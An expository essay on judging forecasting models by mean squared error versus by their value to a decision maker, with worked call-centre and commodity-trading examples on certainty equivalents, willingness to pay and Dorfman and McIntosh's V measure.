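# Ranking forecasting models by their value to a decision maker and by mean squared error

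## Forecast errors, loss functions and decisions

A forecasting model uses past data to predict a number nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's calls to a help line or next month's inflation. Someone choosing among several models needs a way to rank them. The common way is to rank them by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between a model's forecasts and the outcomes. The model with the smallest average comes first. The other way is to rank them by how much the person who acts on the forecasts would pay to have each one. The model with the smallest mean squared error may not be the one its user would pay most for. One reason is that a forecast 50 calls too high and a forecast 50 calls too low have the same squared error but may cost the user very different amounts.

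A call centre manager, for example, sets tomorrow's shift from a forecast of tomorrow's calls. If the forecast is too high, the centre pays wages to people with nothing to do. If it is too low, callers wait, some hang up, and the centre may owe a penalty to the client whose calls it answers. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera, 2018) puts staff costs at 60 to 70% of a call centre's operating budget, so either mistake can be expensive.

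### Errors and loss functions

The forecast error is e = y − f, the actual value y minus the forecast f. If 1,000 people call, a forecast of 950 gives an error of +50 (an under-forecast), and a forecast of 1,050 gives an error of −50 (an over-forecast). *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) uses this convention, but the textbook chapter *Error measures* uses forecast minus demand, so that a positive error means the forecast was too high, as in everyday speech. Switching conventions reverses the sign of the error but leaves the squared error unchanged.

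A loss function assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. In the simplest case, the penalty depends only on the error. Lee (2007), in *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting*, lists three properties that the econometrician Clive Granger required: a zero error has no penalty, no error has a negative penalty, and the penalty never falls as an error moves further from zero in the same direction. These requirements are weak. They allow a loss function to be symmetric, with the same penalty for errors of +50 and −50, but do not require it. Granger's everyday examples suggest that symmetry is rare outside textbooks. Reaching the airport ten minutes late can mean a missed flight, while reaching it ten minutes early means only a short wait. Similarly, a lecture room with ten seats too few causes a different problem from one with ten too many.

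Squared error is the symmetric rule that most researchers use. The mean squared error (MSE) is its average over n forecasts:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)²

The square root of the MSE, the RMSE, is in the units of the quantity being forecast (calls rather than squared calls) and ranks models in the same order. Granger thought squared error was attractive mainly because it is mathematically convenient, and people also use it out of habit. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found squared error in 58 of the 63 articles in *Monthly Weather Review* that scored forecasts by an average error. Businesses use it less often. In the four surveys of firms that Gneiting collected, between 6% and 27% of respondents used it, and in three of the four a percentage measure was the most popular.

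### What the mean squared error measures

The MSE splits exactly into two parts. Call the average error b, for bias, and write each error as e = b + d, where d is that error's departure from the average. Squaring gives e² = b² + 2bd + d². The departures average to zero by construction, so the middle term vanishes when one takes the mean over all forecasts, and what remains is

MSE = b² + variance of the errors.

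A model can therefore do badly by missing in the same direction every day or by missing widely in both directions, and the MSE adds the two kinds of error together. *Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One model forecasts 11 every month, so its errors alternate between −1 and +1. Its bias is zero, its error variance is 1 and its MSE is 1. Another model alternates between forecasts of 9.5 and 11.5, which are half a unit low each time. Its bias is 0.5 and its error variance is zero, so its MSE is 0.25, much lower than that of the unbiased model.

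A change in one month's demand could have reversed that win. If demand in one of the months at 10 had jumped to 20, with the forecasts unchanged, the two MSEs would have been 9 and 11.25, and the order would have reversed. The average absolute error, which weights each error in proportion to its size, would have been 1.8 against 1.5 and would have kept the original order. Squaring makes an error of 10 count a hundred times as much as an error of 1, so a single surprising month can decide a ranking by MSE. That weighting suits a decision maker only if an error of 10 does a hundred times as much harm as an error of 1.

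The same algebra yields the best forecast under squared error. Suppose a forecaster must name one number f for a quantity whose possible values have mean m. The expected squared error is then the variance of the quantity plus (m − f)². The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the other term is zero only when f = m. So the forecast that minimises the MSE is the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible outcomes given what the forecaster knows. Lee derives the same result with calculus, by showing that the derivative of the expected squared error is zero only when the expected error is zero.

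If tomorrow will bring 900, 1,000 or 1,400 calls with equal probability, the mean is 1,100, and forecasting it gives an expected squared error of about 46,700. Forecasting the median, 1,000, gives about 56,700, which is exactly 100² higher. The ranking reverses under absolute error, where the forecast of 1,000 misses by about 167 calls on average and the forecast of 1,100 by 200. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about tomorrow could therefore give different forecasts, and which of them looked more skilled would depend on the scoring.

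Gneiting made the same point by simulation, with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset value. A "statistician" who knew the process and always forecast the true conditional mean had an average squared error of 5.07, against 7.61 for a "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Gneiting concluded that asking for "a forecast" without specifying how it will be scored is not a well-posed request.

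A user who wants the mean may still have no reason to accept the MSE's equal treatment of over- and under-forecasts. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, points out that the mean is the best forecast under every loss function in the Bregman family. Squared error is the only symmetric member of that family, and many of the others penalise errors in one direction more heavily than in the other.

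### From a forecast to money

The manager turns the forecast into an action using a fixed decision rule. Suppose one agent can handle 50 calls a day and the manager divides the forecast by 50, so a forecast of 1,000 calls means 20 agents. Real call centres tend to use a different decision rule, a queueing formula that gives the number of agents needed to answer, say, 80% of calls within twenty seconds. The payoff is the money the manager ends up with, which depends on how many agents are on shift and how many people call. The forecast affects the payoff only through the number of agents.

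Gneiting's general scheme consists of a set of possible outcomes, a set of possible actions, and a loss function L(a, o), which gives the monetary or social loss from taking action a when outcome o occurs. The best action is the one with the smallest expected loss. Scoring a forecast directly is the special case in which the action is the forecast itself, such as announcing "1,000 calls". This may be accurate for a forecaster in a competition, but for the manager it leaves out staffing, wages and penalties.

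Economists who work on forecasting have long wanted accuracy measures to reflect the user's circumstances. Diebold and Lopez write that the right measure comes from the loss that the forecast's user faces. Granger and Machina's *Forecasting and Decision Theory* derives the loss function from the user's preferences, opportunities and constraints instead of adopting a standard one. This derivation requires information that the forecaster often lacks, which may be part of why mean squared error has remained in use for so long.

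Money is still not the end of the chain, because the same sum can matter more to one person than to another. A utility function assigns a number to each payoff according to how much the person prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

EU = Σ P(payoff) × U(payoff)

An example from Daniel Bernoulli, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, shows why the extra step matters. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it returns 10,000 on average. A rich man can sensibly buy it, but a pauper would be foolish to spend his last 9,000 ducats on it. Bernoulli argued that each further ducat is worth less to a person than the one before, so the pauper's possible loss outweighs his larger possible gain.

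A person is risk averse in money if, among payoffs with the same average, they prefer those that are less spread out. In particular, they would take a sure 1,000 over any gamble that averages 1,000. For someone who maximises expected utility, this amounts to having a utility function that flattens as money increases. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility, also part of *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, records the objection that the theory has to use the same flattening curve for people who avoid gambles for different reasons. One coffee drinker may prefer a sure cup to a coin-flip between none and two because a second cup would do nothing for them, while another may enjoy every cup equally but dislike gambling. Philosophers dispute whether this is a defect, but it probably matters little for ranking forecasts, since both drinkers would turn down the same coin-flip.

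### Accuracy, money and the worth of money

The meteorologist Allan Murphy observed that people who call a forecast good may mean different things. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what then happened, from its value, which is the benefit decision makers get by using it. He also included consistency, which is whether forecasters report what they believe. For a user who dislikes risk, the value of a forecast must be further divided into how much money it brings on average and how much that uncertain money is worth to the user.

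An example with invented figures shows how these differ. Over four days the centre receives 1,000, 1,100, 900 and 1,000 calls. With exactly the right number of agents, it makes a profit of 1,000 euros a day. Each surplus agent costs it 100 euros in wages, and each missing agent costs it 300 euros in penalties and lost business. The manager schedules one agent per 50 forecast calls and could use any of three models. In the last column, the four days are equally likely outcomes for tomorrow, and utility is the square root of the payoff, a simple function in which each extra euro adds less utility.

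| Model | Forecast errors | MSE | Average payoff (euros) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +50, +50, +50, −50 | 2,500 | 750 | 27.34 |
| B | −100, −50, −50, −50 | 4,375 | 875 | 29.57 |
| C | +50, −100, 0, 0 | 3,125 | 875 | 29.50 |

The models rank A, C, B by MSE. Model A is never off by more than one agent, but it leaves the centre short on three of the four days, and shortages cost more than overstaffing. Model B forecasts too many calls every day, and its bias of −62.5 calls accounts for 3,906 of its MSE of 4,375. But the manager earns 125 euros a day more with B than with A.

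B and C bring in the same money on average, so a manager who cared only about the average would be indifferent between them. The payoffs are 800, 900, 900 and 900 euros under B, and 700, 800, 1,000 and 1,000 euros under C. Two transfers of 100 euros, each from one day to another with an equal or higher payoff, turn B's payoffs into C's. These transfers widen the spread without changing the average, so anyone who is risk averse in the sense above prefers B, whatever the shape of their utility function. For the risk-averse manager the order is B, C, A, the reverse of the order by MSE. The gap of 0.07 between B and C in the last column has no natural unit. Expressing it in euros requires the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the manager values as much as the risky payoff.

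A model's payoff depends on the manager's decision rule as well as its forecasts, so A is not necessarily the worst model. Suppose the manager notices that A tends to run low and changes the rule, always adding one agent to the number the forecast implies. With A, the centre then has exactly the right staff on three days and two agents too many on the fourth, for an average payoff of 950 euros. Under the same new rule, C still averages 875 and B falls to 775. The models now rank A, C, B by payoff, the same order as by MSE, though no forecast has changed. An MSE can be computed from the forecasts and outcomes alone, but a ranking by value is incomplete unless it states the decision rule.

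## Certainty equivalents and willingness to pay for a forecast

For the call centre manager with square-root utility, acting on model B is worth a sure 874.45 euros a day, and acting on model C is worth a sure 870.06 euros. These sums are the models' certainty equivalents (CEs). They differ by 4.39 euros a day, which the manager can compare with the price of a software licence.

### From forecasts to a certainty equivalent

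The calculation has the same steps for any user:

1. Produce the model's forecast for each day of a past period, using only data from before that day.
2. Apply the decision rule to turn each forecast into an action.
3. Work out the payoff from each action, given what then happened.
4. Assemble the payoffs into a distribution, which lists the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The simplest way is to count every past day as equally likely.
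5. Calculate the expected utility (EU) of this distribution.
6. Find the CE, the sure sum with the same utility.
7. Do the same for the benchmark, and compare the two CEs.

Most of the practical difficulty is in the fourth step. Bastianin and colleagues sorted each day's staffing into seven pay bands, estimated the probability of each band, and used these to compute the expected utility of a manager's total pay over 351 days. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, wanted to value forecasts of the direction of corn and soybean prices with a given hit rate, the share of forecasts that are right. A correct forecast earns far more on a day when prices move a lot than on a day when they move little, so the same hit rate can produce very different profits. They therefore assigned right and wrong forecasts at random to the 250 trading days of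 a year with real prices and recorded the year's profit, repeating this 5,000 times for each hit rate.

Both studies use the exponential utility function, U(x) = 1 − e^(−λx). Here x is the payoff and λ is the risk aversion coefficient, which is larger for people who dislike risk more. The CE is the sum that satisfies U(CE) = EU, so

1 − e^(−λ × CE) = EU

e^(−λ × CE) = 1 − EU

CE = −(1/λ) × log(1 − EU)

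where log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and acting on the benchmark yields 100 euros or nothing, with equal chance. The expected utility is 1 − (e^(−1) + e^0)/2 = 0.316, and the CE is −100 × log(0.684), or about 38.0 euros. The user would swap this gamble, which averages 50 euros, for a sure 38. Acting on a model instead yields 90 or 30 euros with equal chance, which has an expected utility of 0.426 and a CE of about 55.6 euros. The model raises the average payoff by only 10 euros but raises the CE by 17.6 euros, because it also narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes.

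A λ of 0.01 describes someone who is roughly indifferent to a coin-flip that wins 100 euros or loses 50. Dorfman and McIntosh interpret 1/λ as the largest amount a person is willing to lose, and tried values from 10,000 to 1,000,000 dollars. Bastianin and colleagues set 1/λ at 10%, 50% and 70% of the gap between the best and worst bonus pay a manager could collect over the whole period. Interpreting 1/λ as a maximum loss is only approximate, because the amount people will risk depends on the odds. Exponential utility never rises above 1, however large the prize, so a person with 1/λ = 100 would never risk losing more than 69 euros on a coin-flip, but might risk up to 230 if the chance of losing were one in ten.

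There is a shortcut that needs only the mean and variance of the payoff:

CE ≈ mean − (λ/2) × variance

The formula follows from writing the payoff as its mean m plus a departure d. Then 1 − EU is e^(−λm) times the average of e^(−λd). For small λ, e^(−λd) is close to 1 − λd + λ²d²/2, and since the departures average to zero, its average is about 1 + (λ²/2) × variance. Taking the log of 1 − EU and dividing by −λ gives the formula. When the payoff follows a normal distribution, the average of e^(−λd) is exactly e^((λ²/2) × variance), so the formula is exact for any λ.

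In the example, the variances are 2,500 and 900, so the shortcut gives 37.5 and 55.5 euros, close to the true 38.0 and 55.6. When λ is 0.1, the shortcut gives the benchmark a CE of −75 euros, which is badly wrong because the user can never end up with less than zero. The correct figure is 6.9. This problem does not arise for Dorfman and McIntosh's traders. For corn forecasts that are right 65% of the time, a year's trading has a CE of 6,723 dollars when λ is 0.000001 and 6,534 dollars when λ is twenty times larger.

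### Willingness to pay

Suppose the user has wealth w and can use the benchmark for free or buy the model. Their willingness to pay, δ, is the price that makes them indifferent between the two:

E[U(w + π₁ − δ)] = E[U(w + π₀)]

Here E is the probability-weighted average, π₁ is the payoff from acting on the model, and π₀ is the payoff from acting on the benchmark. The user gains by buying the model at any lower price.

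With exponential utility, the wealth and the price separate from the payoff, because e^(−λ(w + π₁ − δ)) equals e^(−λw) × e^(λδ) × e^(−λπ₁). The condition becomes

e^(−λw) × e^(λδ) × E[e^(−λπ₁)] = e^(−λw) × E[e^(−λπ₀)]

The factor e^(−λw) appears on both sides and cancels, so wealth drops out. What remains of each average is 1 − EU, which equals e^(−λ × CE). Substituting this and taking logs gives

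δ = CE₁ − CE₀

So the user in the example would pay up to 17.6 euros for the model, regardless of their wealth. After paying, they have either 72.4 or 12.4 euros, and the expected utility of that gamble is 0.316, the same as the benchmark's.

The user's other income can also be uncertain, as long as it is independent of the payoffs, because its effect on expected utility then factors out in the same way. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves a version of this for organisations. If all departments share an exponential utility function and one department's payoffs are independent of the other departments' payoffs, that department and headquarters put the same price on information that affects only that department.

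Gains in expected utility do not carry over like this, and can rank purchases differently from prices. In an example from the same paper, one department chooses between nothing and an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 dollars. A second chooses between a sure 1,000 dollars and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 2,000 and a 10% chance of losing 2,000. Each could buy advance knowledge of the outcome of its own gamble. With 1/λ at 3,000 dollars, that knowledge raises expected utility by 0.142 in the first department and 0.123 in the second, but the first would pay about 459 dollars for it and the second about 623.

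The definition of δ assumes that the user pays a fixed price. Chalfant, Finkelshtain and Gray (1989) object to this assumption in *The Competitive Firm's Willingness to Pay for Information*. A farmer who buys a perfect forecast of the crop price does not know when buying it whether it will predict a good price or a bad one. The farmer's income is therefore still uncertain, and a fixed fee is due in bad years as well as good ones. Chalfant et al. suggest that the farmer instead pay a risk-neutral seller an amount that depends on the crop price.

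Under such a contract, the user in the example could keep 38.0 euros in every case, paying the seller 52.0 when the model brings 90 and receiving 8.0 when it brings 30. They would be as well off as with the benchmark, but would pay 22.0 euros on average instead of 17.6. The extra 4.4 euros is what the remaining risk in the model's payoff costs them. Chalfant and colleagues conclude that the flat-fee measure can understate what a forecast is worth to risk-averse buyers. That seems right for the total gain available to buyer and seller. They concede, though, that a seller may struggle to finance what amounts to income insurance. A user who is offered a flat price still needs δ.

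### Other utility functions and the performance fee

The cancellation of wealth depends on the exponential form. With the same benchmark and model, a user with square-root utility and no other wealth has an expected utility of 5 under the benchmark, so its CE is 25 euros. The model's CE is 56.0 euros, which is 31.0 higher, but the user would pay at most 26 euros for it. That price leaves them with 64 or 4 euros, whose square roots are 8 and 2, so their expected utility is back to 5. The maximum price is below the difference in CEs because paying makes the user poorer, and with square-root utility the same spread in payoffs does more harm to a poorer person. A user with 1,000 euros of other wealth would pay at most 10.4 euros, slightly more than the rise in the average payoff.

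| Utility function | Other wealth (euros) | Difference in CE | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, λ = 0.01 | 0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.01 | 1,000 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Square root | 0 | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| Square root | 1,000 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

With square-root utility, even the ranking of models by price can depend on the benchmark. Suppose a rival model brings a sure 54 euros. The square-root user with no other wealth has a CE of 54 for the rival, which is lower than the 56.0 for the risky model. But they would pay 29 euros to switch from the benchmark to the rival and only 26 to switch to the risky model. If the benchmark brought a sure 53 euros instead, they would pay about 2.75 euros for the risky model and only 1 for the rival. With exponential utility, a change of benchmark moves every model's δ by the same amount, so the order stays the same.

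*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that the buying price of information equals the difference in CE in all decisions only if the utility function is exponential or linear (linear utility means caring only about the average payoff). With any other function, adding a sure sum to a gamble does not always raise its CE by exactly that sum.

Someone who already has the model might accept a different price to give it up than they would have paid to get it. The square-root user with no other wealth would pay up to 26 euros for the model but would accept 17.1 euros to go back to the benchmark, because the money received makes the benchmark's risk easier to bear. With exponential utility, both prices are 17.6 euros. A follow-up note, *Ordinal Equivalence of Buying and Selling Prices for Information*, shows that the two prices can rank information the same way in a particular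 decision under other utility functions. Only linear or exponential utility can make them do so in every decision.

Researchers in finance usually state willingness to pay as a share of wealth per period, and call it a performance fee. Let R₁ be what one euro grows to over a period when the investor follows the model, and R₀ what it grows to with the benchmark. The fee Φ solves

E[U(W × (R₁ − Φ))] = E[U(W × R₀)]

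where W is the wealth invested. For most utility functions there is no formula for Φ, so a computer searches for it. It tries a fee, compares the two sides, raises the fee if the model is still ahead and lowers it if the model has fallen behind. The left side falls steadily as the fee rises, so there is at most one solution.

With logarithmic utility, Φ can be calculated by hand. Suppose a euro becomes 1.20 or 0.90 with the benchmark, and 1.15 or 0.98 with the model, each with equal chance. Expected utility is equal when (1.15 − Φ) × (0.98 − Φ) = 1.20 × 0.90, which gives Φ = 0.0223. The investor would give up 2.23% of wealth per period for the model, although it raises the average return by only 1.5 percentage points. W cancels because log(W × R) = log W + log R, so an investor who is twice as rich would pay the same percentage, which is twice as much money. With exponential utility and fixed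 payoffs, a richer investor would pay the same amount of money, which is a smaller share of wealth.

In an earlier study, *A Utility Based Comparison of Some Models of Exchange Rate Volatility*, West, Edison and Cho (1992) also compared forecasts by expected utility, using weekly data on five dollar exchange rates from 1973 to 1989. They point out that an investor who underestimates volatility loses more expected utility than one who overestimates it by the same amount, a difference that mean squared error ignores. GARCH models, which predict volatility from its own recent past, gave the highest utility on average. They also did better by mean squared error, but their advantage was less sharp.

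### A price for one user

A value of δ applies only to one user, one decision rule and one benchmark. In the call centre example, changing the decision rule to always add one agent moved model A from last place to first. The benchmark can matter as much. In Dorfman and McIntosh's simulations with λ at 0.00002, a year of trading corn has a CE of −1,879 dollars when the forecasts are right 55% of the time and 2,313 dollars when they are right 60% of the time. A speculator who can stay out of the market would pay nothing for the 55% forecasts and up to 2,313 dollars for the 60% forecasts. A trader who would otherwise have to trade on the 55% forecasts would pay up to 4,192 dollars to switch to the 60% forecasts.

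One objection is that such a number doesn't carry over from one user to another. A mean squared error of 2,500 means the same thing in every call centre that receives the same calls, but a δ of 17.6 euros is of little use to a centre with different wages. Dorfman and McIntosh call this dependence on the user's rules "an advantage", arguing that people buy forecasts to make decisions, so a forecast's worth changes with its use. They admit that their measures are harder to compare across studies than the mean squared error, and suggest that academics agree on standard rules for trading a single contract.

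This reply is convincing for a user deciding what to buy, but less helpful to a weather service that publishes one forecast for thousands of users, each with a different δ. Standard trading rules would make studies comparable, but the resulting δ might not be the price any real user would pay. Dorfman and McIntosh also propose a rescaled expected utility, V, but it too depends on the trading rules and, unlike δ, is not a price.

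Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2017), in *A normalized value for information purchases*, value information purchases without choosing a λ in advance. They consider investors who can buy information before they invest, and give each purchase (the information together with its cost) a single number, the λ of the exponential-utility investor who would be indifferent between accepting and refusing it. The index still assumes a particular kind of investment decision.

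A δ computed from past payoffs is also only an estimate, and researchers in finance test whether a fee could have arisen by chance.

### What people say they would pay

The formula behind all of these prices assumes that people follow their decision rule and maximise expected utility. Researchers can also ask people what a forecast is worth to them, or observe what they pay for one. Either result may differ from the computed δ.

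In *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, Isengildina and Mattos (2015) surveyed economics students at two American universities and analysed 39 questionnaires. The students imagined owning ten shares, bought at 45 dollars each, and chose between forecasts that gave a range for the share price in six months. A reference forecast with a range 4 dollars wide cost 30 dollars. In part of the survey, the researchers varied the price of an alternative forecast and took the price at which a student switched as their willingness to pay. Students would pay about 4 dollars more for a range that contained the eventual share price, and 2.46 dollars less for each extra dollar of width.

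These figures give some indication of which features people like, but probably little of what the forecasts are worth. No money changed hands, and the authors warn that the values depend on the 30-dollar starting point. With ten shares, a 30-dollar forecast pays for itself only if it improves the decision to hold or sell by an average of at least 3 dollars a share. The questionnaire didn't require students to check whether it would. Students also knew the final price when they judged the forecasts, while real buyers have to decide before they know whether the range will contain it.

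Recent experience with forecasts also affects how much people say they would pay for them. *Weathering Climate Change* examines how farmers use probabilistic weather forecasts. Farmers who had experienced false alarms in experimental games did worse in later rounds and reported a lower willingness to pay for a real forecast service. A stated price therefore partly reflects the buyer's beliefs about forecasts, which may differ from the forecaster's long-run record.

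A laboratory experiment with real money allows a direct comparison between stated and computed values. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 people at the University of Arkansas 25 dollars each. The subjects knew the probability that a black ball would be drawn, which would cost them 20 dollars unless they had paid 5 dollars for protection. Before deciding whether to buy protection, they could buy a signal about the ball's colour. The signal came from a "gremlin" chosen at random from a group whose make-up the subjects knew. Some gremlins told the truth, some always said black and some always said white, so the mix determined how often the signal gave false alarms and how often it missed a black ball. Each subject stated a value for each of six signals, between 0 and 5 dollars in steps of 50 cents, and received the signal only if a randomly drawn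 price was no higher than that value.

In the usual form of this procedure, buyers pay the drawn price, so they gain nothing by stating a false value. The paper describes its buyers as paying the value they stated. This may be loose wording, but if they did pay their stated value, they had a reason to state less than the signal was worth to them.

For a subject who cares only about average money, the computed value of a signal is the amount by which it lowers the average cost. If the chance of a black ball is 20%, going without protection costs 4 dollars on average, less than the 5 dollars that protection costs. With a perfect signal, the subject pays for protection only when the ball is black, at an average cost of 1 dollar, so the signal is worth 3 dollars. If the signal also gives a false alarm for half of the other balls, a subject who follows it pays for protection 60% of the time, at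 an average cost of 3 dollars, so the signal is worth only 1 dollar.

Stated values were close to the computed ones on average, but only 22% were within 50 cents. A quarter were too high by at least a dollar, and another quarter were too low by at least 83 cents. The average stated value rose from $0.86 when the chance of a black ball was 10% to $2.10 when it was 50%, although the computed value peaks at 30%. Subjects also reacted too little to costly errors. Each extra dollar of expected loss from missed black balls added about 29 cents to the gap between stated and computed value. The estimate for false alarms was 42 cents, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

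Ugarov and colleagues found that neither risk aversion nor errors in calculating probabilities could fully explain this. They think many subjects did not distinguish between false alarms and misses. When the chance of a black ball is 10%, raising the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points should lower a useful signal's value by 45 cents, while the same increase in the miss rate should lower it by 15 cents. At a 50% chance, the figures are 25 and 75 cents. But the values subjects stated changed about equally with both error rates at every probability. When asked to explain their choices about protection, 70 of 206 mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins. If they priced the signals the same way, they treated errors with very different costs as equally bad, much as mean squared error does, even though their own money was at stake.

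## The incremental value of information and how it differs from a price

Bastianin and colleagues report two figures in euros for each of their call centre models. δ is the manager's willingness to pay for the model, and ΔV is the incremental value of information, calculated with a formula that Dorfman and McIntosh proposed in 1997. Although both are in euros, only δ is a price the manager would pay. For the best model, δ stays near 1,687 euros at all three levels of risk aversion in the study, while ΔV falls from 481 euros to 14 as risk aversion rises.

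### How Dorfman and McIntosh derive V

Dorfman and McIntosh start with a perfect forecast. A trader who always knows which way the price will move runs no risk, so they say the forecast is worth its full payoff, π*.

To value imperfect forecasts, they borrow a rule from consumer theory. A shopper who buys both bread and cheese should keep adjusting the quantities until the last dollar spent on each adds the same utility. If one more slice of cheese then adds twice as much utility as one more slice of bread, it must also cost twice as much. Prices are therefore in the same ratio as marginal utilities, where marginal utility means the utility that one more unit adds. A trader either buys a forecast or does not, so Dorfman and McIntosh take its marginal utility to be the whole expected utility of acting on it. This gives

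V / π* = EU / U(π*)

V = π* × EU / U(π*)

The incremental value ΔV is the V of a model minus the V of the benchmark.

They apply the formula to simulated trading in corn and soybean futures. The trader holds one contract for 5,000 bushels, buying when the price is forecast to rise and selling when it is forecast to fall. Each purchase and sale together cost 50 dollars, and the trader also loses interest on a deposit of 10% of the contract's price. At 1988 prices, a year of perfect forecasts earns 36,969 dollars on corn and 120,331 dollars on soybeans.

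The table compares V with the certainty equivalent for corn. The "cautious" trader has a λ of 0.00002 and the "bold" trader has a λ of 0.000001.

| Forecasts that are right | V, cautious (dollars) | CE, cautious | V, bold | CE, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −9,564 | −6,340 | −6,324 | −6,181 |
| 60% | 3,195 | 2,313 | 2,499 | 2,503 |
| 70% | 13,867 | 10,907 | 11,182 | 11,061 |
| 80% | 22,934 | 19,593 | 19,861 | 19,693 |

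A trader who follows forecasts that are right half the time loses money because of trading costs. The trader reverses position about 125 times in 250 days, which costs about 6,250 dollars.

### Problems with the argument

The perfect forecast is free of risk only because the simulation holds prices fixed. The 5,000 runs differ only in which days the forecasts get right, so with perfect forecasts every run is the same. Someone buying the forecasts in January 1988 would not have known how much prices would move that year, and so could not have known π*. Chalfant and colleagues' farmer faces the same uncertainty when buying a perfect price forecast.

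Even a riskless payoff of π* is worth π* only to someone who would otherwise earn nothing. Dorfman and McIntosh write that people would pay only for profit beyond what they could make without the forecaster. The assumption of no other earnings is reasonable for a trader who would otherwise stay out of the market. It fits the call centre badly, because 15,093 of the 18,603 euros in π* are fixed pay that the manager receives regardless of forecast quality.

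The rule about price ratios works for bread and cheese because the shopper can buy a little more of one and a little less of the other. A trader choosing one forecasting system cannot make such adjustments, and should buy whenever the price is below what the system is worth to them. The prices of two systems therefore need not be in the same ratio as their utilities.

The step from marginal utility to expected utility is the weakest. A forecast adds the expected utility of having it minus the utility of going without it. This difference equals EU only if going without has a utility of zero, and the zero point of a utility function is a convention. Dorfman and McIntosh say in a footnote that fixing the value of a perfect forecast amounts to choosing the scale of the utility function. Doubling every utility leaves V unchanged because the factor cancels in the ratio, but adding a constant to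 every utility changes V.

In *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, Bickel (2008) writes exponential utility as −e^(−λx), which is Dorfman and McIntosh's function minus 1. Both functions imply the same choices and certainty equivalents. But with Bickel's function, the formula for V becomes π* × e^(λ(π* − CE)). For the cautious corn trader, this formula would give lower values for better forecasts: 87,904 dollars for forecasts that are right 50% of the time, 52,331 dollars for forecasts that are right 80% of the time and 36,969 dollars for perfect forecasts.

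V therefore makes sense only with the version of the utility function that gives a payoff of zero a utility of zero. With that version, if the forecast's CE is between zero and π*, V/π* is the probability p at which the user is indifferent between acting on the forecast and taking a gamble that pays π* with probability p and otherwise nothing. For the cautious trader with 80% accuracy, p is 0.62, and V is the average payoff of that gamble, 0.62 × 36,969 dollars.

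A risk-averse person would pay less for a gamble than its average payoff. In the earlier example, the benchmark pays 100 euros or nothing with equal chance. If a perfect forecast would bring 100 euros, the benchmark's V is 50 euros, although the user would accept a sure 38 euros in place of the benchmark.

### Why V and CE always give the same ranking

For exponential utility, the expected utility of acting on a forecast is 1 − e^(−λ × CE). Substituting this into the formula for V gives

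V = π* × (1 − e^(−λ × CE)) / (1 − e^(−λπ*))

For one user and one decision, λ and π* are constants. As CE rises, e^(−λ × CE) falls and V rises. So if one model has a higher CE than another, it must also have a higher V.

Bastianin and colleagues report that ranking their models by ΔV is consistent with ranking them by willingness to pay. This agreement follows from the formula, so it is not independent evidence that either ranking is right. Dorfman and McIntosh also chose hog-price forecasts by V and by CE, and the two methods earned different profits at several values of λ. With the same inputs, both methods should have picked the same forecast every quarter, so the difference must come from rounding or some other detail of the calculation.

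V and CE rank forecasts in the same order but assign them different amounts. The utility curve is concave, so between zero and π* it lies above the straight line joining its values at those two points. V is therefore higher than CE for any forecast that has positive value but is not perfect. When CE is negative, V is lower than CE. In soybeans, the cautious trader's V for 80% accuracy is 98,644 dollars, and the CE is 68,501 dollars.

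A trader who treats V as the price to pay for forecasts could end up worse off. Suppose the cautious trader pays 22,934 dollars for corn forecasts that are right 80% of the time. Trading on them is worth as much to the trader as receiving 19,593 dollars for certain, so buying them leaves the trader 3,341 dollars worse off than staying out of the market.

### Risk aversion and the value of accurate forecasts

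Dorfman and McIntosh's main conclusion from the simulation is that more risk-averse people value accurate forecasts more highly. They explain that a good forecast reduces risk, and that people who dislike risk will pay more to reduce it. The V columns seem to support this, since at 80% accuracy V is about $3,100 higher for the cautious trader than for the bold one.

The cautious trader's CE is lower at every accuracy level from 50 to 80%, in both corn and soybeans. At 80% accuracy in corn, the extra dislike of risk lowers the CE by about 100 dollars. The risk is small because a year's profit is the sum of 250 days' results, so lucky and unlucky days largely cancel out.

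V is higher for the cautious trader because it is measured against a gamble between 36,969 dollars and nothing. The cautious trader particularly dislikes this gamble and needs a 62% chance of winning to consider it as good as the forecasts, while the bold trader needs only 54%.

The conclusion is slightly better supported for a trader who must trade on one forecast or another. The cautious trader would pay $25,933 to move from forecasts that are right 50% of the time to ones that are right 80%, and the bold trader would pay about $60 less. This 0.2% difference is much too small to account for the gap in V.

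### Why ΔV shrinks as risk aversion grows

Write CE₀ for the benchmark's certainty equivalent. Subtracting the benchmark's V from the model's gives

ΔV = π* × e^(−λ × CE₀) × (1 − e^(−λδ)) / (1 − e^(−λπ*))

If CE₀ is positive, e^(−λ × CE₀) shrinks towards zero as λ grows, and ΔV goes with it.

This happens even when there is no risk. Suppose the benchmark earns 1,000 euros for certain, the model 1,200 and a perfect forecast 1,500. Anyone would pay up to 200 euros to use the model instead of the benchmark, whatever their λ. But ΔV is 193 euros when λ is 0.0001, 129 when it is 0.001, 6.4 when it is 0.005 and 0.06 when it is 0.01.

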